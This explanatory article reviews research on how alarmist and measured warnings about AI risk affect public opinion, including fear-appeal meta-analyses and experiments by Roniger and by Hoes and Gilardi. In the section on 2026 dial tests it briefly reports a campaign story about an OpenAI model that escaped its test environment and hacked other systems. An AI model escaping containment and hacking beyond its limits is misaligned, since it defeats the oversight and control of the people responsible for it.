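# Alarmist and measured messages about AI risk, and how the public receives them

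## What counts as alarm, and how its effects are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to need human thought, such as writing, programming or recognising a face. Researchers, company heads, campaigners and officials have all warned the public about it. Some warn of human extinction, others of lost jobs, faked election videos or a rival country pulling ahead. They also disagree about tone, because a frightening message might move people to act or might only make the debate more hostile. Which effect it has is partly a question of fact, which researchers and campaign groups try to answer by showing people messages and recording what changes.

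An alarmist message stresses how severe, likely or near a danger is, with little about uncertainty or remedies. A measured message covers the same danger and supplies some of what is missing: the uncertainty, the context, the benefits of the technology, or something workable to do. Take the risk that criminals use AI to break into hospital computers. Two invented messages about it might run like this:

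> *Alarmist:* Criminals now have AI that breaks into hospital computers. The next attack could shut your emergency room, and it could come tonight.

> *Measured:* AI makes it easier for criminals to find flaws in hospital software. Nobody knows how many attacks will succeed. Hospitals that install updates quickly and keep offline copies of their records recover much faster.

The word "alarmist" describes how a message is built. An alarmist message can be true, and it can be about any subject. For example, a campaigner might frighten listeners about job losses but discuss extinction calmly, with probabilities and proposals.

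Whether a message is alarming is also separate from whether it is accurate. The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, recalls the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Six months before the launch, the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order" from failing seals in the booster rockets. NASA's managers aimed for a reassuring 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed put the risk near 1 in 100. The seals failed and seven people died. Boisjoly's alarming memo was accurate, but Price chose a case in which the alarm was right, and people who distrust alarm can cite cases in which it was wrong.

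### Three views of how to warn

The best-known plain warning of the worst outcome is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence calls for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems. No leader of Meta had signed when it was released.

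The Center for AI Safety gave two reasons for the statement. It wanted a short text that would make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks, which they had found hard to do. It also wanted to create common knowledge, meaning that everyone who worries knows that many respected people share the worry, and knows that the others know it too. The sentence is alarmist by the definition above, since it names the worst outcome and gives no probability, date or remedy, although its tone is flat. In the separate *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for guardrails and institutions to be in place early, and said that misinformation and malicious use should be addressed at the same time. The signatures show that prominent experts would put their names to such a warning, but they are not evidence of how it affected ordinary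 newspaper readers.

Other critics of the industry want the public to hear about immediate harms, meaning those AI already causes or soon will, such as bias, misinformation, scams and job loss. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily M. Bender answered the one-sentence statement in Scientific American with *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their list includes wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They see existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, as a fantasy that distracts regulators from these harms. They argued partly that chatbots cannot reason and resemble an enormous Magic 8 Ball, the fortune-telling toy. That description has not held up, but the list of harms does not depend on it. Bender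 and Hanna later made the wider argument in a book, *The AI Con*, and discussed it on the public broadcaster KQED.

Bender had already made a related point with three colleagues in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts blame from companies to machines: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They asked for laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. These critics object to the subject and accuracy of the warnings rather than to their alarmed tone. Hanna and Bender, in Scientific American, themselves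 called synthetic text a "noxious and insidious pollutant", which is about as alarmed as the sentence they were criticizing.

The objection to alarm as such has a longer history. Adam Thierer's *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013) is about social networks, online privacy and hacking. He defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology, especially to its use by young people. Technopanics rely mainly on threat inflation, a term from foreign-policy research for attempts by elites to create more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify". Thierer expects frightened people to grow suspicious of one another, and the public to stop believing groups that keep raising the alarm. He also expects small dangers to draw attention away from large ones, and legislators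 to seek controls on information.

Thierer cites Gmail as an example of a panic that passed. When Google introduced it in 2004, privacy advocates campaigned against its practice of matching advertisements to the words in each email. Legislators did not intervene, users got used to it, and by mid-2012 about 425 million people were using Gmail. But users could equally have accepted the practice in return for free storage, even though they still disliked it. The number of users is consistent with both explanations.

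Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, applied the argument to AI. They grant that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats" and that many critics have raised concerns in a levelheaded way. But they reject fear as a method, and they accuse the Center for AI Safety of having "raised the rhetorical panic level". They say that companies profit from the fear, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and that news outlets profit too. An editor at the *Guardian* reported that a piece on AI's worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on the best cases.

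Weiss-Blatt and colleagues mainly argue that fear produces bad policy. Their evidence is mostly historical, such as the internment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War and domestic spying after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their evidence from AI is weaker. They concede that most governments had not acted on the sweeping proposals they warn against, and the one outright ban they describe, Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT in 2023, arose from privacy concerns. *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* (2026), published in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, again blamed mistaken predictions of disaster for holding back important technology.

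The scientific journal *Nature* made both criticisms in a 2023 editorial. Its editors used the headline to urge readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk with serious discussion of actual risks. Price and Connelly (2023) replied that July in *Nature and the Machines*, and Price then turned the reply into a general rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms apply this rule when they treat many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a real one does much more harm. Price takes a standard from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per ten million flights. He treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk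 people should accept from a technology that could destroy the species.

One objection is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a big enough disaster, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny and that some leading scientists in the field are worried. He adds that we don't have to choose between short-term and long-term risks, since good regulation must deal with both.

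His rule is a good reason for governments and scientists to study the danger. It does not settle what to tell the public, or how, because a justified warning can still leave its audience unmoved, distrustful or eager for the wrong law. Thierer's boy-who-cried-wolf argument and the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk makes people care less about immediate harms, are both predictions about audiences that experiments can test.

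### What a message can change

Most of the experiments study emphasis framing, which means changing people's opinions about a subject by choosing which considerations to present. The overview *Framing Theory* distinguishes it from equivalency framing, in which two logically equivalent versions differ only in wording, such as a surgeon describing a 90% chance of survival or a 10% chance of death. Emphasis frames present "qualitatively different yet potentially relevant considerations", a phrase the overview takes from the political scientists Chong and Druckman.

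The hospital messages differ in emphasis. The measured one includes facts about updates and offline copies that the alarmist one lacks. If the two messages led readers to different opinions, an experimenter could not tell whether the tone or the extra facts caused the difference. To separate the two effects, the experimenter would need a third message that is frightening but contains the same facts as the measured one.

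Researchers then have to decide which reaction to record. The usual candidates are these:

| Outcome | A typical question |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk | How likely is it that AI will cause serious harm in the next ten years? |
| Policy support | Should companies need a licence to build the most powerful AI systems? |
| Salience (how high an issue ranks among all the problems people think important) | Which of these problems matters most to you? |
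| Trust | How much do you trust the people who sent this message? |
| Action | Will you write to your representative? Or, better, did you? |

One of these can change without the others changing. A nurse who reads the alarmist hospital message might now think an attack more likely, which is a rise in perceived risk. A campaigner who asked her only about the risk would report a success. But her support for a licensing law hasn't changed, because she has a low opinion of regulators, and her rent is still her biggest worry. She trusts the sender less, because she suspects that a security firm wrote the message to sell something. She does nothing, because the message suggested no action and gave her no sense of efficacy, the researchers' term for a belief that a response would work.

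*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects on opinion were also small in the more realistic studies, where people saw competing frames. The experiments were not about AI, but they are a reason to be wary of treating a rise in worry as a sign that people will act, and of testing a message without a competing one.

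### How researchers test a message

The strongest common design is the experiment with random assignment. Researchers recruit people, usually online, and a computer randomly chooses who sees the message. The others, the control group, see nothing or read about something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics and prior worry about AI, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the message. The weakness is that participants read the text only once, in a setting where they are asked to read something they might have scrolled past at home. Most also answer within minutes, so their answers don't show whether the effect lasts for days or years.

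In a before-and-after survey, researchers ask the same people the same questions before and after they see a message. This detects small shifts well because each person's later answers are compared with their own earlier ones. But without a control group, researchers can't separate the message's effect from the effects of anything else that happened in between, including the first round of questions. Someone who has just rated the danger of AI may guess what the study is about, then either repeat the first answer to be consistent or change it to please the researchers. Many good studies add a control group and compare its change in answers with the change among people who saw the message.

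Campaign groups often have a dozen slogans and want to know which to use. A MaxDiff test (short for "maximum difference") repeatedly shows people different small sets of messages and asks them to pick the most and least compelling in each. The method is efficient because two choices settle several comparisons. If someone sees messages A, B, C and D and picks A as most compelling and D as least, we know their preference in five of the six possible pairs, all but B against C. A statistical model then turns many such choices into a ranking. The ranking is purely relative, so if all the messages are weak, even the top one may persuade nobody. People are also not very good judges of what would change their own minds.

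Some people object to message testing itself. The open letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, and concern about organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. It criticises the motives for testing but doesn't address whether the tests work.

In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial to rate a script second by second as they hear it. A graph of the ratings shows a scriptwriter the exact phrase at which people lost patience. But the groups are small and seldom a random sample of the public, and the dial records a passing reaction, while a sentence that is unpleasant to hear can still change what the listener thinks a week later.

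In repeated polls, researchers ask new samples of the public the same question over months or years. This is the only one of these designs that tracks opinion in everyday life, where people encounter all the competing messages. It cannot show what caused a change, since a warning, a product launch and a round of layoffs may all fall in the same month. Small changes may also be noise. With 1,000 people in each of two polls, a result near 50% can shift by about four points through sampling chance alone.

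The wording of questions and people's willingness to answer them can skew any survey, as a dispute over a poll of AI researchers showed. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 took part, roughly one in seven. Half of the respondents put the chance that AI causes extinction, or some similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or more. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said he had declined to answer because some questions told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that people keen to be heard were more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who led the survey, defended asking the question and pointed out that her team had invited a wider pool of researchers after earlier criticism.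 The critics gave good reasons why the figure might be off, but none of them could say by how much.

### Reading a result

Suppose researchers randomly assign 300 people to read the alarmist hospital message and 300 to a control group. Everyone then rates their worry about AI from 1 to 7. The readers average 4.6 and the control group 4.2, so the effect of the message is the difference, 0.4 points.

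How far to trust that number depends on how much people vary and on how many took part. Say the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average, is 1.5 in both groups. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would bounce around if the researchers ran the study again with new people, is

1.5 × √(1/300 + 1/300) ≈ 0.12.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors (1.96) to either side of the estimate, so here it runs from about 0.16 to 0.64. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, so the result is called statistically significant. With 50 people in each group, the same difference of 0.4 would have an interval from about −0.19 to 0.99, which includes zero, so the message might have had no effect.

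A statistically significant effect can still be small. Dividing the 0.4-point difference by the standard deviation of 1.5 gives a standardised effect of about 0.27, which can be compared across studies that use different scales. By a rule of thumb common in psychology, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. With an effect of 0.27, a randomly chosen reader would be more worried than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The same average change could come from every reader shifting a little, or from 30 of the 300 readers jumping four points while the rest did not change.

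Suppose the measured message raised worry by 0.2 points in another group of 300, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.44. The difference between the two messages' effects is also 0.2, with the same interval, so the experiment has not shown that either message raises worry more than the other, even though the interval for the alarmist message alone excludes zero.

Preregistration and correction for multiple tests are safeguards worth looking for in any study of this kind. Preregistration means that researchers publish their questions and planned analysis before they collect the data, so that they cannot later present a lucky result as the one they were looking for. A correction for multiple tests sets a stricter threshold for each result. Without it, twenty tests at the usual 5% level will produce one false positive on average, even if the messages have no effect.

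## An article that frightens and an article that gives hope

Johanna Roniger, a master's student at the University of Oxford, tested the effect of tone on 1,200 Americans for her dissertation. She randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each read a different article about catastrophic AI risk, and the control group read none.

Roniger wrote the articles herself to keep them comparable. In all three, she explained that AI is advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misuses them or they escape human control. The fearful article covered only these dangers. The hopeful article was more optimistic and described promising efforts to reduce the dangers, while the mixed article began with fear and moved on to hope. This makes the fearful article alarmist and the other two measured. Like the two hospital messages, the articles differ in their facts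 as well as their tone.

### What the readers answered

The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Participants rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high) and estimated the chance of a disaster within five and ten years. All the questions about existential risk showed the same pattern. Few participants gave the highest rating, but the share was 9% among those who read the fearful article, compared with 2% in the control group. With about 300 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is roughly 3 to 11 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Readers of the fearful article were also a third as likely as the control group to give the lowest rating.

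Participants were also asked whether they supported a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support for it. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. The articles' effects may still differ a little, since a true difference of a tenth of a standard deviation would usually not reach significance with groups of 300.

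The fearful article raised support most for a six-month pause on some AI development, even though the question summarized differing opinions about it. Support for the pause was higher among people who felt afraid and lower among those who felt hopeful. Perhaps readers who learn that experts are working on a danger see less need for a pause.

Roniger also asked whether people would look for more information about AI risks, or start a conversation about them, in the next six months. Readers of the fearful article and readers of the hopeful one were both slightly more inclined to do so than the control group.

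A campaigner has a reason to prefer the fearful article when seeking a pause, but not when seeking a regulator. Roniger also noticed that Republicans already rated the risks higher yet supported regulation less, so alarming them further may not increase their support for it.

### Fear, credibility and belief in the remedy

To find out why the articles worked, Roniger looked for mediators, reactions through which a message affects the final answer. She had asked readers what they felt, how credible they found the article and how effective they thought regulation would be.

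Here is the calculation with invented numbers. Suppose the fearful article raises fear by 1 point and lowers credibility by 0.5 points, compared with the hopeful one. Suppose also that, among people who read the same article, each extra point of fear is associated with 0.5 points more perceived risk, and each extra point of credibility with 0.2 points more. The added fear then raises perceived risk by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 points, and the lost credibility lowers it by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 points. Overall, the fearful article raises perceived risk by 0.4 points more than the hopeful one, and the difference would be 0.5 points if readers found both equally credible.

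Roniger found that the frightening article raised perceived risk mainly by arousing fear, though its lower credibility weakened this effect. Fear was also associated with more support for a regulator. The hopeful article aroused less fear, but it made up for this because its readers found it more credible and had more faith that regulation would work.

The lower credibility is slight evidence for Thierer's worry that alarm uses up trust. But he was predicting the effect of groups repeatedly raising the alarm, and these participants read one article by an author they had no history with.

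The analysis of mediators is also weaker evidence than the comparison of articles, because only the articles were randomly assigned. Someone who was already worried about AI might both feel more afraid while reading and give a higher risk rating afterwards, and the analysis would wrongly attribute that rating to the fear. Belief in regulation has the same problem. In a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, reported in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who trusted the government to regulate AI were more supportive of regulation, and people who trusted companies to develop it safely were less supportive. That fits Roniger's result, but people who want regulation for other reasons may also persuade themselves to trust the regulator.

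### Why a remedy should matter

The communication researcher Kim Witte had argued since the early 1990s that a frightening message needs a believable remedy. Experiments on fear appeals, messages meant to persuade people by frightening them, had given conflicting results. In many experiments, more frightening messages were more persuasive, but in others the messages backfired. Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* to explain both results, and applied it to public warnings in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995).

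In the model, people first judge how bad a threat is and how likely it is to hit them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American officials announced that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, but the public hardly responded, because people thought their own homes were safer than average.

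If the threat seems serious, people then judge whether the remedy works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will put some on, which Witte calls controlling the danger. Someone who thinks it is too late for sunscreen controls the fear instead, by refusing to think about cancer, denying the risk or deciding that the message is manipulative. People switch from the first response to the second at a critical point, when the threat begins to outweigh their confidence in dealing with it. If a message gives no remedy, people rely on what they already believe.

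Witte cites a poll taken near two French nuclear power stations after the Chernobyl accident. Only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened.

Roniger's results fit only part of this theory. Readers who believed in the remedy tended to support regulation. But under the theory, the fearful article, which offered no remedy, should have pushed many readers into denial, yet far fewer of its readers dismissed the risk than in the control group. Readers found it less credible, which might be a mild form of the suspicion Witte describes. The policy questions may also have improved the fearful article's results, because they named a remedy the article had left out.

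The model is also an awkward fit for AI, since one person can't take a protective step comparable to putting on sunscreen. Witte classes angry protests by a reactor's neighbours as a way of controlling fear, alongside denial, but a campaigner who wants a new law might count the same protests as a success.

### What other experiments on fear found

Many experiments have tested fear appeals, mostly about health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants. Compared with milder messages or none, fear appeals had a standardised effect of 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. That effect is small by the usual rule of thumb, but well above zero.

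They also tested two versions of the idea that fear needs a remedy. The strong version holds that a frightening message without a remedy backfires, and the weak version that it only works less well. The data supported the weak version, and the researchers found no type of message, recommended behaviour or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average. Some individual studies did show a reversal. In one on bulimia, a message that described asking for help as difficult had an effect of −0.60, while one that described it as easy had an effect of 1.40, though each figure is based on only 22 people.

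*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined self-efficacy and response efficacy separately. It pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, included only intentions and behaviour as outcomes, and found an overall effect of 0.31. The table gives the average effect of fear appeals with and without each kind of efficacy information.

| Reassurance in the message | Effect with it | Effect without it |
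|---|---|---|
| Either kind (Tannenbaum and colleagues) | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| The remedy works (Bigsby and Albarracín) | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| You can carry it out (Bigsby and Albarracín) | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Telling people that the remedy works roughly doubled the effect, while telling them that they could carry it out added nothing. This helps AI campaigners, because their readers can do little alone but can judge whether a law would work. It also matches the belief that Roniger found behind the hopeful article's success. But only one of the 84 papers varied self-efficacy separately from response efficacy, so the last row is weak evidence. Albarracín also worked on both reviews, and the later one reused more than half of the earlier one's sample, so the two are not independent.

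The sceptics are mainly concerned with whether fear changes behaviour. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that measured what people did and varied threat and efficacy separately. Such an experiment needs at least four groups to show what fear does with and without a remedy. Only six studies qualified. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (an effect of 0.31), and stronger efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (an effect of 0.71). Fear without a believable remedy did not backfire in these studies, but it did not change behaviour either.

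Six studies is very few, but they measured behaviour, which campaigners care about most and the wider literature seldom measures. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles on frightening messages about vaccines, found just one study that measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine than people who saw one without.

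A more frightening message is not always more persuasive. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared highly and moderately frightening messages in 21 samples and found a difference of −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. The interval is wide, but the result gives writers no reason to make an already frightening message more frightening. They also found no support for terror management theory's predictions about when mentioning death helps or hurts, which weakens one objection that *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) raises to extinction messages.

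Fear appeals worked better for things people do once, such as getting a vaccination, than for habits such as exercise (effect sizes of 0.43 and 0.21). By analogy, it may be easier to frighten someone into signing a petition than into years of campaigning.

This evidence comes mainly from health campaigns. The closest category to AI is environmental and social issues, where people usually have to act together. For these issues, Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24 across 13 samples, but Bigsby and Albarracín, who left out attitudes, found 0.06 across 11. If AI warnings are more like warnings about pollution than about smoking, the usual average of about 0.3 is too high for them.

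### How far the AI experiment can be trusted

Roniger used only one article for each tone, so it isn't clear which feature of the articles caused the differences between her groups. The hopeful one might have done well because of a single convincing example, or because it was better written. When a reader raised this problem, Roniger agreed that the texts differed in ways other than tone, and said this was why she had asked people what they felt. Using several articles for each tone would have been a better safeguard.

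She also measured ten outcomes, with six questions about risk, two about policy and two about people's plans. Comparing each pair of the four groups on every question gives 60 possible comparisons, enough for about three false positives. The rise in perceived risk is too large and consistent to be one of them, but the small effects on people's plans could be.

Roniger acknowledged that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, had trouble choosing the right statistical analysis and had only a summer for the work. She called some of it "rather exploratory" and wanted others to validate it. She also did not check whether anyone later looked up AI risk or talked about it.

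Later experiments varied other features of AI messages. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and colleagues gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about a risk such as deepfakes or biased facial recognition. Some stories followed one victim and others gave statistics. Both kinds raised concern, and the researchers recommend vivid stories, ideally with an identifiable victim. A University of Zurich team compared headlines about catastrophic risks with headlines about present ones.

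Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) came closer to Roniger's design in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, which reports two preregistered experiments on 862 and 868 people in Germany. Participants read an article that stressed either the risks of AI or the progress it brings. In the first experiment, the progress article made people trust AI more. In the second, participants talked to a chatbot after reading. Those who had read about progress were less afraid, and lower fear was associated with a better opinion of the chatbot. These results support the idea that messages affect people partly through fear. But the researchers measured opinions of AI systems rather than support for laws, and neither article was designed to test whether including a remedy matters.

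Unlike the six studies of behaviour, none of these experiments varied fear and efficacy separately. Campaigners are combining the two anyway. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes tests that the firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. All four audiences responded well to a story in support of safety guardrails. It began with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. The ratings can't show how much of the story's appeal came from the frightening events and how much from the promise of guardrails.

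## Headlines about extinction and headlines about present harms

The script that did well in the dial tests put lost jobs and future catastrophes into one story. But many critics of extinction warnings think the two subjects compete, so that people who worry about machines escaping control worry less about biased software and faked videos. Political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this distraction hypothesis on 10,800 people in 2024. The university announced the results in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* and described them as the first systematic data on the question.

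### Why extinction talk might distract

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema in 2023 by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, makes the most detailed case for the hypothesis. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, funders have limited money, and academics cannot study every danger at once. They add that people take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so one dramatic subject can dominate public debate. They compare extinction by AI to a large asteroid strike, on which governments spend little because the chance is low and other problems are more pressing.

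Richards and colleagues also expect laws written for one danger to work badly for the other. Limiting the open release of AI models makes sense if the aim is to stop a superintelligent system from spreading beyond human control, but it might get in the way of rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies. They want some research on existential risk to continue and object only to making it a global priority.

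Other critics blame the companies. The 2023 *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* warned that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. It added that the image lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Hanna and Bender, in *Scientific American*, pointed to the summer of 2023, when company executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments on AI risk that the two critics considered toothless. Bender was still critical in May 2026, when Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* quoted her describing the companies' warnings as part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power".

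The companies have taken different sides, though. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema article, is a vice president at Google, and Nick Clegg also argued for focusing on current problems when he was head of global affairs at Meta.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into premises and test each step. One premise is that extinction talk increases hype and investment. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about extinction. They add that more investment could also pay for work on current problems. In response to the claim that executives dominate the debate, they note that academics, politicians and civil society figures also signed the extinction statement. Uuk works for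 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check these objections for themselves.

The critics predict that people will care less about present harms after hearing about extinction, and that institutions will spend their money and time on the wrong danger. Hoes and Gilardi tested the first prediction.

### Five headlines and three questions

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three preregistered experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and allowed nobody to take part twice. Study 1 had 3,000 participants in the United States in February 2024. Study 2 had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom that May, and Study 3 had 4,800 in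 the United States that June.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned the participants in each study to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines, with the opening text of the articles, about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not in style. Because each group read five headlines, the results also depended less on any single text than Roniger's did. But participants read only sober newspaper prose, which may affect readers differently from a tabloid front page.

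The main difficulty was measuring concern. In Study 1, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a particular problem. Hoes and Gilardi called this measure capability, but they came to suspect that it mixed up how probable an outcome is with how much it would matter. In Study 2 they instead asked separately about likelihood, the chance of the outcome within ten years, and impact, how significant it would be if it happened. In Study 3 they used all three measures.

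Rating likelihood and impact separately matters because extinction talk could distract people by making other problems look small. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity might think biased hiring software is as common as ever but hardly worth worrying about, so her likelihood rating would stay the same and her impact rating would fall. If the headlines also convinced her that AI is more powerful than she had thought, her likelihood rating might rise, and a question that combined the two could show no change.

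### What changed

The table shows the published effects of reading the extinction headlines compared with reading nothing. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The last column shows the P value corrected for multiple tests.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
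| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
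| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

As expected, the headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point in both studies that measured this on a five-point scale. The result was weaker in Study 3, where the rise was 0.31 on a ten-point scale. That is about 3% of the distance from 1 to 10, whereas a rise of 0.25 is about 6% of the distance from 1 to 5, so part of the apparent effect may depend on the number of points on the scale.

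The distraction hypothesis predicts that ratings of immediate harm would fall. Six of the seven estimates rose instead, although only the rise in Study 1 remained significant after the correction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the results to show that extinction warnings clearly increase concern about immediate harms. That is too strong, since Study 3, the largest of the three, found no significant rise after the correction.

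Participants also rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones, and AI as less capable of causing them. The university summarised this by saying that people were "much more worried" about present risks. The LessWrong essay objects, with good reason, that people can think an outcome is less likely and still be just as concerned about it. When asked about impact, participants rated existential harms, immediate harms and benefits about equally. It seems strange to rate a threat to humanity as no more significant than biased software, but perhaps a scale ending at 10 leaves little room above a serious harm.

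Campaigners who test their messages have also ranked extinction below jobs as a theme, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that messages centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation.

### How 0.04 became 0.25

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, enough for three or four false positives at the usual 5% level, so the 0.31-point rise in Study 3, with a P value of 0.04, is weaker evidence than it looks.

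The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, multiplies each P value by the number of tests. Study 3 had 24 hypotheses, so 0.04 would become 0.96. This guards well against false positives but hides many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is gentler. It ranks the P values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests and then divides by its rank. If 0.04 was the fourth smallest of the 24, the adjusted value would be

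0.04 × 24 / 4 = 0.24,

which is close to the published 0.25. The main text does not name the method Hoes and Gilardi used, but their figures fit this one. On that reading, anyone who accepted this result, and all those with smaller P values, should expect up to a quarter of them to be false.

Correcting P values usually works against researchers, because they want to show that something had an effect. Here it also helped Hoes and Gilardi, who were arguing that extinction headlines do not reduce concern about immediate harms. The clearest evidence against them was a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in Study 2. The correction raised its P value from below 0.005 to 0.051, just over the 0.05 threshold, and they describe the result as a trend towards decreased impact. Narrowly missing the threshold is not a good reason to dismiss the result, which is also what one would expect if extinction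 made other problems look small.

The better reason to doubt the Study 2 result is that Study 3, which had more participants, did not replicate it. The estimate in Study 3 was a rise of 0.11 points. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each participant in that study rated one statement of each kind, while each participant in Study 3 rated them all. These differences might matter, but nobody predicted that either would reverse the effect, and chance is a simpler explanation for one odd result among dozens.

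### No sign of distraction, or no distraction?

A nonsignificant result may only mean that the study was too small to detect the effect. To check, researchers decide on the smallest effect that would matter and see whether the confidence interval excludes it.

The published effects and P values for Study 3 imply rough 95% intervals of about −0.18 to 0.40 points for the impact of immediate harms and about −0.18 to 0.32 for their likelihood. This is good evidence against a fall of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Extinction headlines did not wipe out these participants' concern about bias or job loss.

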